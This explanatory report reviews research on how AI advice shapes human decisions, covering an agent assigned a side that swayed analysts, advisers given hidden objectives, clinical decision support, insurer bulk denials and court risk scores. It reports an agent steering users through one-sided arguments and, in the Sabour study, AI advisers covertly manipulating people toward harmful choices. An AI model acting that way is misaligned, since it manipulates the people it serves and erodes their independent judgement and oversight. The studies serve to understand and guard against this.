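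KIberblick compares this with anchoring, the tendency of the first number or proposal in a discussion to pull later ones towards it, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Anchoring probably explains part of the result, but the agent also supplied reasons. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative. In 39 per cent of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

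### What the analysts noticed

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When they justified those decisions, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. About 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that someone had fixed the agent's position in advance. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

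The 15 per cent is easy to overinterpret, because someone asked why she measured yield per hectare will normally give a reason, not the name of whoever suggested it. The analysts' sense of ownership is also understandable, since they did the work and submitted the report. The main problem is that the organisation receiving these justifications would see professionals giving sound technical reasons and could not tell that a coin flip had selected many of those reasons. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

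People behave in much the same way without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price swayed them as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own professional judgement.

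The analysts' research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably predict which of them would resist the agent, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. However, the trial had only 50 people, so it could have missed all but large differences.

Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, report a more encouraging result. Twenty professionals used the same agent to complete a data-science test from a real hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts finished less but more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. The two studies may be compatible. An expert can recognise an invalid solution, but a defensible choice has no flaw to find, so expertise might protect people from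 an agent's errors but not from its preferences. Both studies are too small to establish whether it does.

### The analysts who worked alone

Herdağdelen and colleagues recruited 61 analysts, 11 of whom chose not to use the agent. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55 per cent of the analyses done without the agent, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The analysts who worked without the agent also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65.

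These percentages amount to about six analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. The 11 also chose to work without the coding agent, so they may differ from the others in skill, habits or how seriously they took the task. Still, the gap is large, and it makes sense that an agent that writes competent code would prevent coding errors. The agent therefore seems to have made the analyses sounder while settling most of the judgement calls in them. An organisation that banned it to protect its analysts' independence could end up with more faulty analyses.

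The trial has other weaknesses. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, so it guards less well against choosing an analysis to suit the data. That matters more for the borderline results than for the 72-point effect. The trial also used one model, one task and synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less. Someone who had studied farm productivity for a decade would probably have had firm views on how to measure it.

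The researchers also told the agent to take sides, which an ordinary user wouldn't do. But when they ran it without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Ordinary agents evidently have leanings too, although the trial did not test how strongly an uninstructed agent argues for them or how often people follow. Even a weaker effect could do more damage in ordinary use than in the trial, because the trial assigned sides by coin flip and so pushed analysts in different directions, while a model's own leanings would push all its users the same way. Their matching reports would then look like independent confirmations. IT之家 relays the researchers' warning that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus.

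### Persuasion or deference

Whether this is a problem depends partly on why the analysts went along. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, called the result a classic case of subliminal manipulation. That seems too strong, because the agent gave its reasons openly, its instructions required honesty, and both options were defensible. An analyst with no prior view who adopts yield per hectare after hearing a sound argument for it has done nothing obviously wrong. If she thinks the two measures are equally good, even a slight argument should decide her choice. On this reading, the 86 per cent figure mainly reflects how open the questions were.

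A coin flip decided which argument the analysts heard, which makes it harder to defend their choices as sensible responses to good arguments. Whether they chose yield per hectare or yield per dollar depended mainly on that argument, and most would presumably have found the opposite case convincing had the coin landed the other way. Courts let the defence speak even though a juror who hears only the prosecution may also respond sensibly to good arguments. The analysts' choices also mattered because together they could decide whether the service continued.

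Varying the quality of the argument could distinguish persuasion from deference. A persuaded analyst should move further toward the agent's preference for a strong case than for a weak one, and hardly at all for a bare recommendation, whereas a deferential analyst would move about as far for any of them. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave the question open, and the trial cannot separate the two because it had no group whose agent stated a preference without arguing for it. Analysts' repetition of the agent's arguments doesn't separate them either, because people repeat reasons that convinced them and also borrow reasons to defend what they have already done.

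The answer matters less for who had real authority, because either way the agent's lean settled most of the analytical choices while the analyst kept the formal right to make them. The trial assigned that lean at random, whereas in ordinary use the model's training and instructions would set it. The usual measures of over-reliance would miss this influence. As Herdağdelen and colleagues point out, they count how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice, so they work only when there is a right answer.

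### Written reasons in a real competition

A field experiment led from Harvard Business School compared AI advice with and without reasons (Lane and Boussioux, 2025, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*). In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 early-stage innovations. One group worked alone, a second saw an AI system's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

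Organisations often ask for explanations so that approvers can judge a recommendation on its merits. Here, evaluators had to get through many entries quickly, and the explanations made them rely on the AI more instead of strengthening their own judgement. The effect was strongest when a rationale was persuasive and coherent across the judging criteria. Evaluators seem to have taken coherence as a sign that the verdict was sound, but a language model can write a coherent rationale for almost any verdict, so coherence is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

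Earlier versions of the study separated objective criteria from subjective ones, which depend on personal judgement. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) found that AI assistance made evaluators more likely to fail an entry, especially on subjective criteria. The written rationales influenced subjective assessments at every level of expertise. This matches the analyst trial, where the agent had the most room to steer because the evidence did not determine an answer.

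Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) report in *The Narrative AI Advantage* that when the AI recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, evaluators who engaged more deeply with the recommendation agreed with it more. The link was strongest among evaluators who saw no rationale. Perhaps people who study a recommendation without a rationale come up with their own reasons for it. But the evaluators chose how long to spend on each recommendation, so they may have spent longer on entries with real weaknesses.

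Extra agreement with the AI isn't necessarily harmful, and both groups with AI advice outperformed the evaluators who worked alone. But according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the experiment, explanations could make a recommendation more persuasive without making the decision more accurate. The explanations also discouraged evaluators from overriding the AI when an override would have helped. The researchers judged accuracy against the verdicts of four human experts, which is a weaker standard than whether an innovation later succeeded.

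### Advisers with hidden aims

The AI systems in both of these experiments were at least meant to give defensible answers. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advisers that were not. The 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each scenario had one best option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser.

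One group had a neutral adviser. The second group's adviser had a hidden objective. Its instructions assigned 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third group's adviser had the same kind of objective and a set of established psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt.

| Share of cases or participants, per cent | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
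|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Shifted to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Shifted to the best option, purchases | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Called the adviser helpful, purchases | 97.5 | 86.8 | 78.9 |
| Mentioned a possible ulterior motive, purchases | 0 | 13.2 | 28.9 |

Sabour and colleagues' abstract gives the first neutral figure as 35.8 per cent instead of 28.3, which would make the effect on purchases somewhat smaller but still large. The version published in *PNAS* in September 2026 reports shifts of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The choices were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money.

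The adviser's hidden objective was enough to produce the effect, and adding manipulative tactics did not reliably increase it. Most people still found the adviser helpful, so an organisation that surveys its staff about whether an AI system is useful will learn little about whose interests its advice serves.

The 72-point effect among the analysts is larger than any shift in this experiment, but the two studies measured different things, so the comparison doesn't show that honest argument is the stronger force. Sabour and colleagues' participants could resist by noticing that an option was bad, while the analysts had no bad option to notice. Some of the advice on purchases also aroused suspicion, most often when the adviser used tactics, whereas no analyst suspected that the agent had been assigned a side. Training people to spot manipulation might therefore help against a dishonest adviser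 but do little against an honest one that argues for only one side. KIberblick makes the same point about reviewing such work, noting that a check that looks only for errors will not find this influence because nothing in the decision is wrong.

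## Clinical decision support, from followed errors to ignored alerts

Clinical decisions usually have a right answer, unlike the analysts' evaluation of the farming cooperative. A biopsy, an expert panel or a pharmacist's review can often show afterwards whether a machine's advice was correct, so researchers can count both the bad advice that clinicians follow and the good advice they reject.

*Clinical decision support* is software that advises clinicians as they work, commonly in two forms. An *interruptive alert* appears when a doctor enters an order, for example to warn that a new drug may interact badly with one the patient already takes. A *diagnostic suggestion* names a likely disease or grades a scan, often before the doctor has reached a conclusion.

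Clinicians tend to dismiss most alerts, including some that matter, but accept many wrong suggestions. Alerts warn against a decision the doctor has just made and are often irrelevant to the patient, whereas suggestions supply an answer the doctor still needs and are usually right. The easiest response to an alert is to click past it, which leaves the doctor's order in place, but the easiest response to a suggestion is to accept the machine's answer. A doctor in a hurry is therefore more likely to keep real authority over a prescription than over a diagnosis.

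### Alerts that doctors dismiss

The *override rate* is the share of proposals that the approver rejects or changes. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports a rate of 79.8 per cent for drug interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis of 16 articles, found a rate of 90 per cent. Most of these systems apply fixed rules about which drugs conflict and do not learn from data.

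*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021. Most of the time, they seem to have been right to do so, since pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended something different in only 3.2 per cent of cases. Almost half of the alerts concerned a single pairing of two types of blood thinner. The system also looked for overlapping prescriptions across too long a period and did not account for relevant facts about the patient, such as ECG results.

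An override rate cannot show whether the overrides were justified. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, many of which had pharmacists or doctors go back over the overrides and judge them. In one of these, by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts (which advise on prescribing for patients with weak kidneys) at almost the same rate. The reviewers judged the two sets of overrides very differently:

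| Per 100 alerts | Overridden | Appropriately | Inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77 | 71 | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78 | 9 | 69 |

The *false override rate*, the share of correct proposals that the approver rejects or changes, is more informative than the override rate. If every alert the clinicians accepted was correct, their false override rate was about a fifth for allergy alerts and three-quarters for kidney alerts, a difference that a hospital tracking only overrides would have missed.

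Across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, the share of drug-interaction alert overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 per cent, which is too wide a range to reflect only differences between doctors. The reasons that prescribers enter don't establish whether an override was appropriate either. One of the most common is "will monitor", but an alert log doesn't show whether anyone monitored the patient.

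Doctors override some warnings after careful thought, but some overrides are dangerous. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors had to ring a pharmacist for a daily password before they could override a warning about a drug combination. They overrode 65.3 per cent of the warnings even after hearing the pharmacist's reasons against the combination. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care prescribers who overrode most often, in a system that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Reviewers judged 68.2 per cent of these overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

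### Why alerts lose their effect

Researchers often blame ignored alerts on *alert fatigue*, a term that covers two explanations. Clinicians may receive more alerts than they can sort through, or they may stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Each year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about care such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and about 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders and fewer than one in a hundred of the drug alerts.

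The evidence favoured overload as the explanation. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept any given one. At that rate, if clinicians accept 20 per cent of reminders when they get three per visit, they would accept about 14 per cent at four and 10 per cent at five. Acceptance also fell when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time.

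These comparisons are between clinicians, so unmeasured differences in their patients or habits could explain part of the pattern. Earlier studies also disagree. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode, and a study in which the response rate to one type of alert fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

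The timing of alerts matters as well as their volume. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and being prompted to update the resuscitation status. Another participant felt no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that staff had stopped relying on them. A survey of fatigue might miss that problem.

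Language models could make alerts more relevant because they can read the whole record instead of matching pairs of drugs. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks the clinician's work at points such as diagnosis and treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) explains that the tool shows green when no action is needed, yellow for advice and red when the clinician must review something. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later trial at 16 Kenyan facilities, which randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language-model tool and followed 9,691 patients. The tool improved the quality of decisions, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But ReachMD reports that treatment failed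 in 2.2 per cent of visits with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it, a difference that was not significant. Because failures were so rare, the trial would probably have missed a modest benefit.

### Wrong suggestions that clinicians follow

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a systematic review of studies mostly from healthcare, estimated that wrong advice from decision-support systems raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26 per cent. Later experiments with more capable systems have found larger effects.

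*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, singles out a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image appeared beside a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

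| Experience of radiologist | Correct when the AI was right, per cent | Correct when the AI was wrong, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The table overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because part of each gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. Hospitals would also be unlikely to buy an AI that errs on 12 out of 40 images.

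Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help doctors recognise a bad suggestion from an AI model. In the study, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia too often in patients aged 80 or over. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time on their own, and a biased model's predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians could also see which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, the drop was 9.1 points, but the difference between the two drops was small enough to be chance. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, also notes that the visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

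Training doctors about AI has not been enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

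The 14-point figure is an average over all six cases, including three in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a larger trial from 2026, gave 72 doctors with AI training recommendations from a newer ChatGPT model, again with errors in half the cases. Doctors who also saw accuracy ratings for the recommendations scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. Every participant received some wrong advice, so the trial could not measure how much harm that advice did.

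### Citations that seem to support an answer

Many medical AI systems now cite sources so that doctors can check the answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied what doctors do with such citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw the answer and cited passages from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

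CORA helped considerably. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right answers spoiled. But their response to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought a citation backed it up:

| Share of physicians' final answers that were right | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | None did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
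| Physician right at first, CORA wrong | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians abandoned a correct answer about two-thirds of the time when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a cited passage can be about the right disease or drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. Such a citation may be worse than none, because doctors who read it feel they have checked the answer.

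The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have given higher ratings. The experiment therefore shows a strong association between apparent support and deference, but not how much of the deference the citations caused.

### Agreement with an error is not always deference

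A trial of AI for diagnosing lung tissue shows that pathologists can miss most of an AI's errors with little resulting harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those. Only 12 cases in the whole trial met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. With AI, pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses that they had got wrong without it.

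The pathologists would presumably have made most of the 93 errors anyway, because the tissue that misled the model also misled them. Counting every shared error as deference would greatly exaggerate the AI's influence. The low catch rate would still matter if the model began to fail more often. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, a study of neck arteries, similarly found that 33 of 800 readings by junior doctors were right without AI and wrong with it. These were mainly borderline cases, where a wrong suggestion is hardest to recognise.

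### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In most of these experiments, the share of wrong advice stayed constant. A hospital also needs to know whether its doctors would notice if a good system began to malfunction. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this experimentally in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026.

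The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. They could replay a recording as often as they liked and also saw it as a graph. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in validation as 96 per cent, but the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand so that 90 per cent were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with the graph of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

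Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected the second group to catch more errors, because they had to think for themselves before the AI could influence them.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58 per cent is also the catch rate for that block. The judge-first group did worse there, with 52 per cent compared with 65 per cent for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Its initial answers had not become less accurate over the session. With two possible answers and an AI that was always wrong, participants could lose accuracy only by switching from a correct answer to the AI's.

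Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Participants could have detected it from how often they disagreed with the AI. A doctor who classifies 80 per cent of recordings correctly, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on about 26 per cent of recordings in the first block and 80 per cent in the last.

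Many doctors seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion from these disagreements. In the judge-first group, confidence in the initial answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, even though the accuracy of those answers held up. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96 per cent accuracy led doctors to question themselves instead of the machine. Nobody told them which answers were right, so they had only their own hearing to weigh against that figure. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) also conclude in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

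The study has limits that matter for its more surprising result. Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, though experience did not change the findings. The gap between the groups in the last block was 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 7, so the true difference could be small. It is safer to conclude that judging first did not help in this experiment than that it does harm. The decline was also much steeper than in most real failures, and the mismatched graphs appeared at the same time as the worst advice, so the study cannot separate their effects. A doctor on a ward would have less time, but would also have the patient's symptoms and other test results.

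### When clinicians give AI too little weight

Other trials have found that clinicians underused good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised American doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored a median of 76 per cent with the model and 74 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

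*AI Consilium* describes later trials with more favourable results. In a 2025 trial, GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about managing patients, though the doctors took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the doctors did not reliably beat the AI working alone in either trial. Most of these trials used written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. Written cases favour the AI because somebody has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts.

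Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues ran an experiment with radiologists that helps explain the missing gain. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray.

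In an invented example of underweighting, a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction contains further evidence that should multiply those odds by 8, giving 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. If she gives that evidence half its proper weight, she multiplies by the square root of 8, about 2.8, and ends at 41 per cent. If treatment starts at 50 per cent, she wrongly withholds it. The second error can have the opposite effect. If the AI has only reacted to a shadow she has already noticed, its agreement adds little, and she may become too sure. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, a hospital should usually give each case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both.

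These results are compatible with the mammography experiment because the two studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues looked specifically at cases in which they had made the AI wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues compared radiologists' use of a real model with the best possible use of it. A radiologist who always gives the AI half the proper weight will gain too little when it is right and will still sometimes be misled when it is wrong.

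The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study both rejected good advice and followed bad advice. They adopted CORA's correct answer only 64 per cent of the time when their own had been wrong, and kept their own correct answer only 65 per cent of the time when CORA was wrong. If they had copied CORA on every question, about 87.5 per cent of their answers would have been right, compared with the 82.6 per cent they achieved. They had trouble telling good advice from bad, so urging doctors to trust AI more or to trust it less would reduce one error and increase the other.

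The differences in setting probably matter too. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw a finished grade that they could simply accept, while those in the other experiment saw probabilities that they had to combine with their own view. Professional background may also matter. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. That paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classifying images relied mainly on their own judgment. Specialists judging images in their own field have more reason to do so than people reading short cases outside theirs. But Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists were specialists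 too, so expertise can explain at most part of the difference.

### Skill without the machine

An approver can catch errors only if she could do the work herself, and regular use of AI may erode that ability. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on screen during the examination. According to ThePrint, the researchers looked at colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

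Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the system arrived and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less attentive when working without the AI, although Time notes that the cause is unclear.

The main objection is that the study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to use AI at random, so other changes between the periods may explain the result. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Doctors also did not choose at random which patients to examine with AI, so those examined without it may have had fewer adenomas.

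Another figure gives some support to these doubts. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had any AI, according to eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*. If the AI helps doctors find growths, as its makers intend, either the doctors' skill had declined enough to outweigh that help or the patients and working conditions had changed. The study cannot separate the two. Three months is also a short time for someone who has done 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill, though perhaps long enough to lose a habit of attention, which might be easier to regain.

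### Insurers' doctors and bulk denials

Doctors also approve decisions about who pays for care. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation of one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna's PxDx system checked claims against a list of the tests and procedures the company would pay for with each diagnosis. When a claim didn't match the list, the system put it in a batch for denial, and a company doctor signed the batch.

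Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took ten seconds and that the doctors did not open the patients' files. At that speed they could not have told justified denials from mistaken ones, so they would almost certainly have signed a different batch just as readily.

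Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, and that it covered routine, low-cost services and helped the company pay doctors faster. The reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from receiving care, but a patient could still receive an unexpected bill. Even without AI, a simple rule can take over a decision as completely as a sophisticated model can.

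Cigna designed a process that gave its doctors no time to judge claims, whereas the doctors in the experiments had gradually come to trust a machine. If a claim required only matching codes, Cigna could have let the software issue denials openly. Instead, it had doctors sign decisions that the software had already made, which made the denials look like medical judgements.

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in federal court in California in July 2023, patients argued that Cigna had denied their claims without the individual review by a doctor that it owed them. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and allowed part to continue, but did not decide whether Cigna had wrongly denied the claims.

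## Risk scores in courts, prisons and policing

A *risk score* estimates how likely someone is to do something that officials want to prevent. A pretrial score covers the period between arrest and trial, when a released defendant might miss a court date or commit a crime. A sentencing score covers reoffending after conviction. Most of these tools are much simpler than current AI. They add up points for facts such as age and past convictions, using weights that statisticians worked out from old court records. A judge still has to approve or reject what any of these tools proposes, and American judges have often rejected it, unlike the Cigna doctors who signed denials in bulk.

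### From a score to a default

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 American counties use, turns a defendant's age and criminal history into separate scores for missing court, new crime and new violent crime. A second formula combines these scores with the county's resources and tolerance for risk. It then recommends either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to leave jail, or release on a signed promise to return.

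The second formula contains a policy choice that crime data cannot settle. Kentucky's former pretrial tool gave defendants up to 24 points and labelled totals below 6 low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that this covered 90 per cent of cases, although judges had been granting such release in only 32 per cent. To match what judges were already doing with the same scores, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14.

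A tool's output can reach the judge in three forms:

| Form | What the judge learns | What it takes to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The defendant is at moderate risk | Nothing, because a score does not tell the judge what to do |
| Recommendation | The defendant should go free without money bail | Choosing something else |
| Presumptive default | The defendant goes free without money bail unless the judge objects | Giving a reason |

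Kentucky moved from the first form to a weak version of the third. Before and after the law, a court officer interviewed the defendant in jail, calculated the risk score and phoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes. The law made the risk level a compulsory part of that call and required judges to give a reason for departing from the recommendation. But according to Albright, a judge could satisfy this requirement by saying a couple of words to the officer, such as "flight risk".

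*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive a written report with the scores, the recommendation and details of the case. The judges generally decide from this report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes.

### The rule that the judge decides

The best-known American ruling on sentencing scores came in the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis. His pre-sentence report included results from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report warned that the scores should not determine how severe a sentence was or whether someone went to prison. The trial judge still cited the COMPAS result, along with other factors, in ruling out probation. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the tool's secrecy prevented him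 from challenging its scientific validity.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. Justice Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that a court may consider a COMPAS score if it observes certain limits and cautions. The trial judge's independent reasons for the sentence supported the ruling. The majority had sometimes used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably, so the chief justice wrote a concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* to stress that a court may consider a score but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain meaningfully, on the record, how they reasoned about the score.

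The distinction between considering a score and relying on it is hard to apply. A judge who would have imprisoned Loomis without the score and a judge who changed her mind because of it could write the same explanation. Requiring judges to record their reasons can reveal when a judge has none, but the analysts in Anthropic's trial gave sound reasons for choices that a coin flip had largely determined.

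Appeal courts do not necessarily examine how much a risk score influenced a sentence. In *Brooks v. Commonwealth*, a 2004 Virginia case, the trial judge favoured a recommended sentence that a risk score had lengthened over the shorter one that would otherwise have applied. The appeal court held that he had properly exercised his discretion and did not ask how much he had relied on the score. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) argues that the judge's formal discretion therefore shields the decision from claims of unfairness, even though nobody has measured the tool's influence.

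### Kentucky's return to old habits

In the months after Kentucky's law took effect, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), which cites a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

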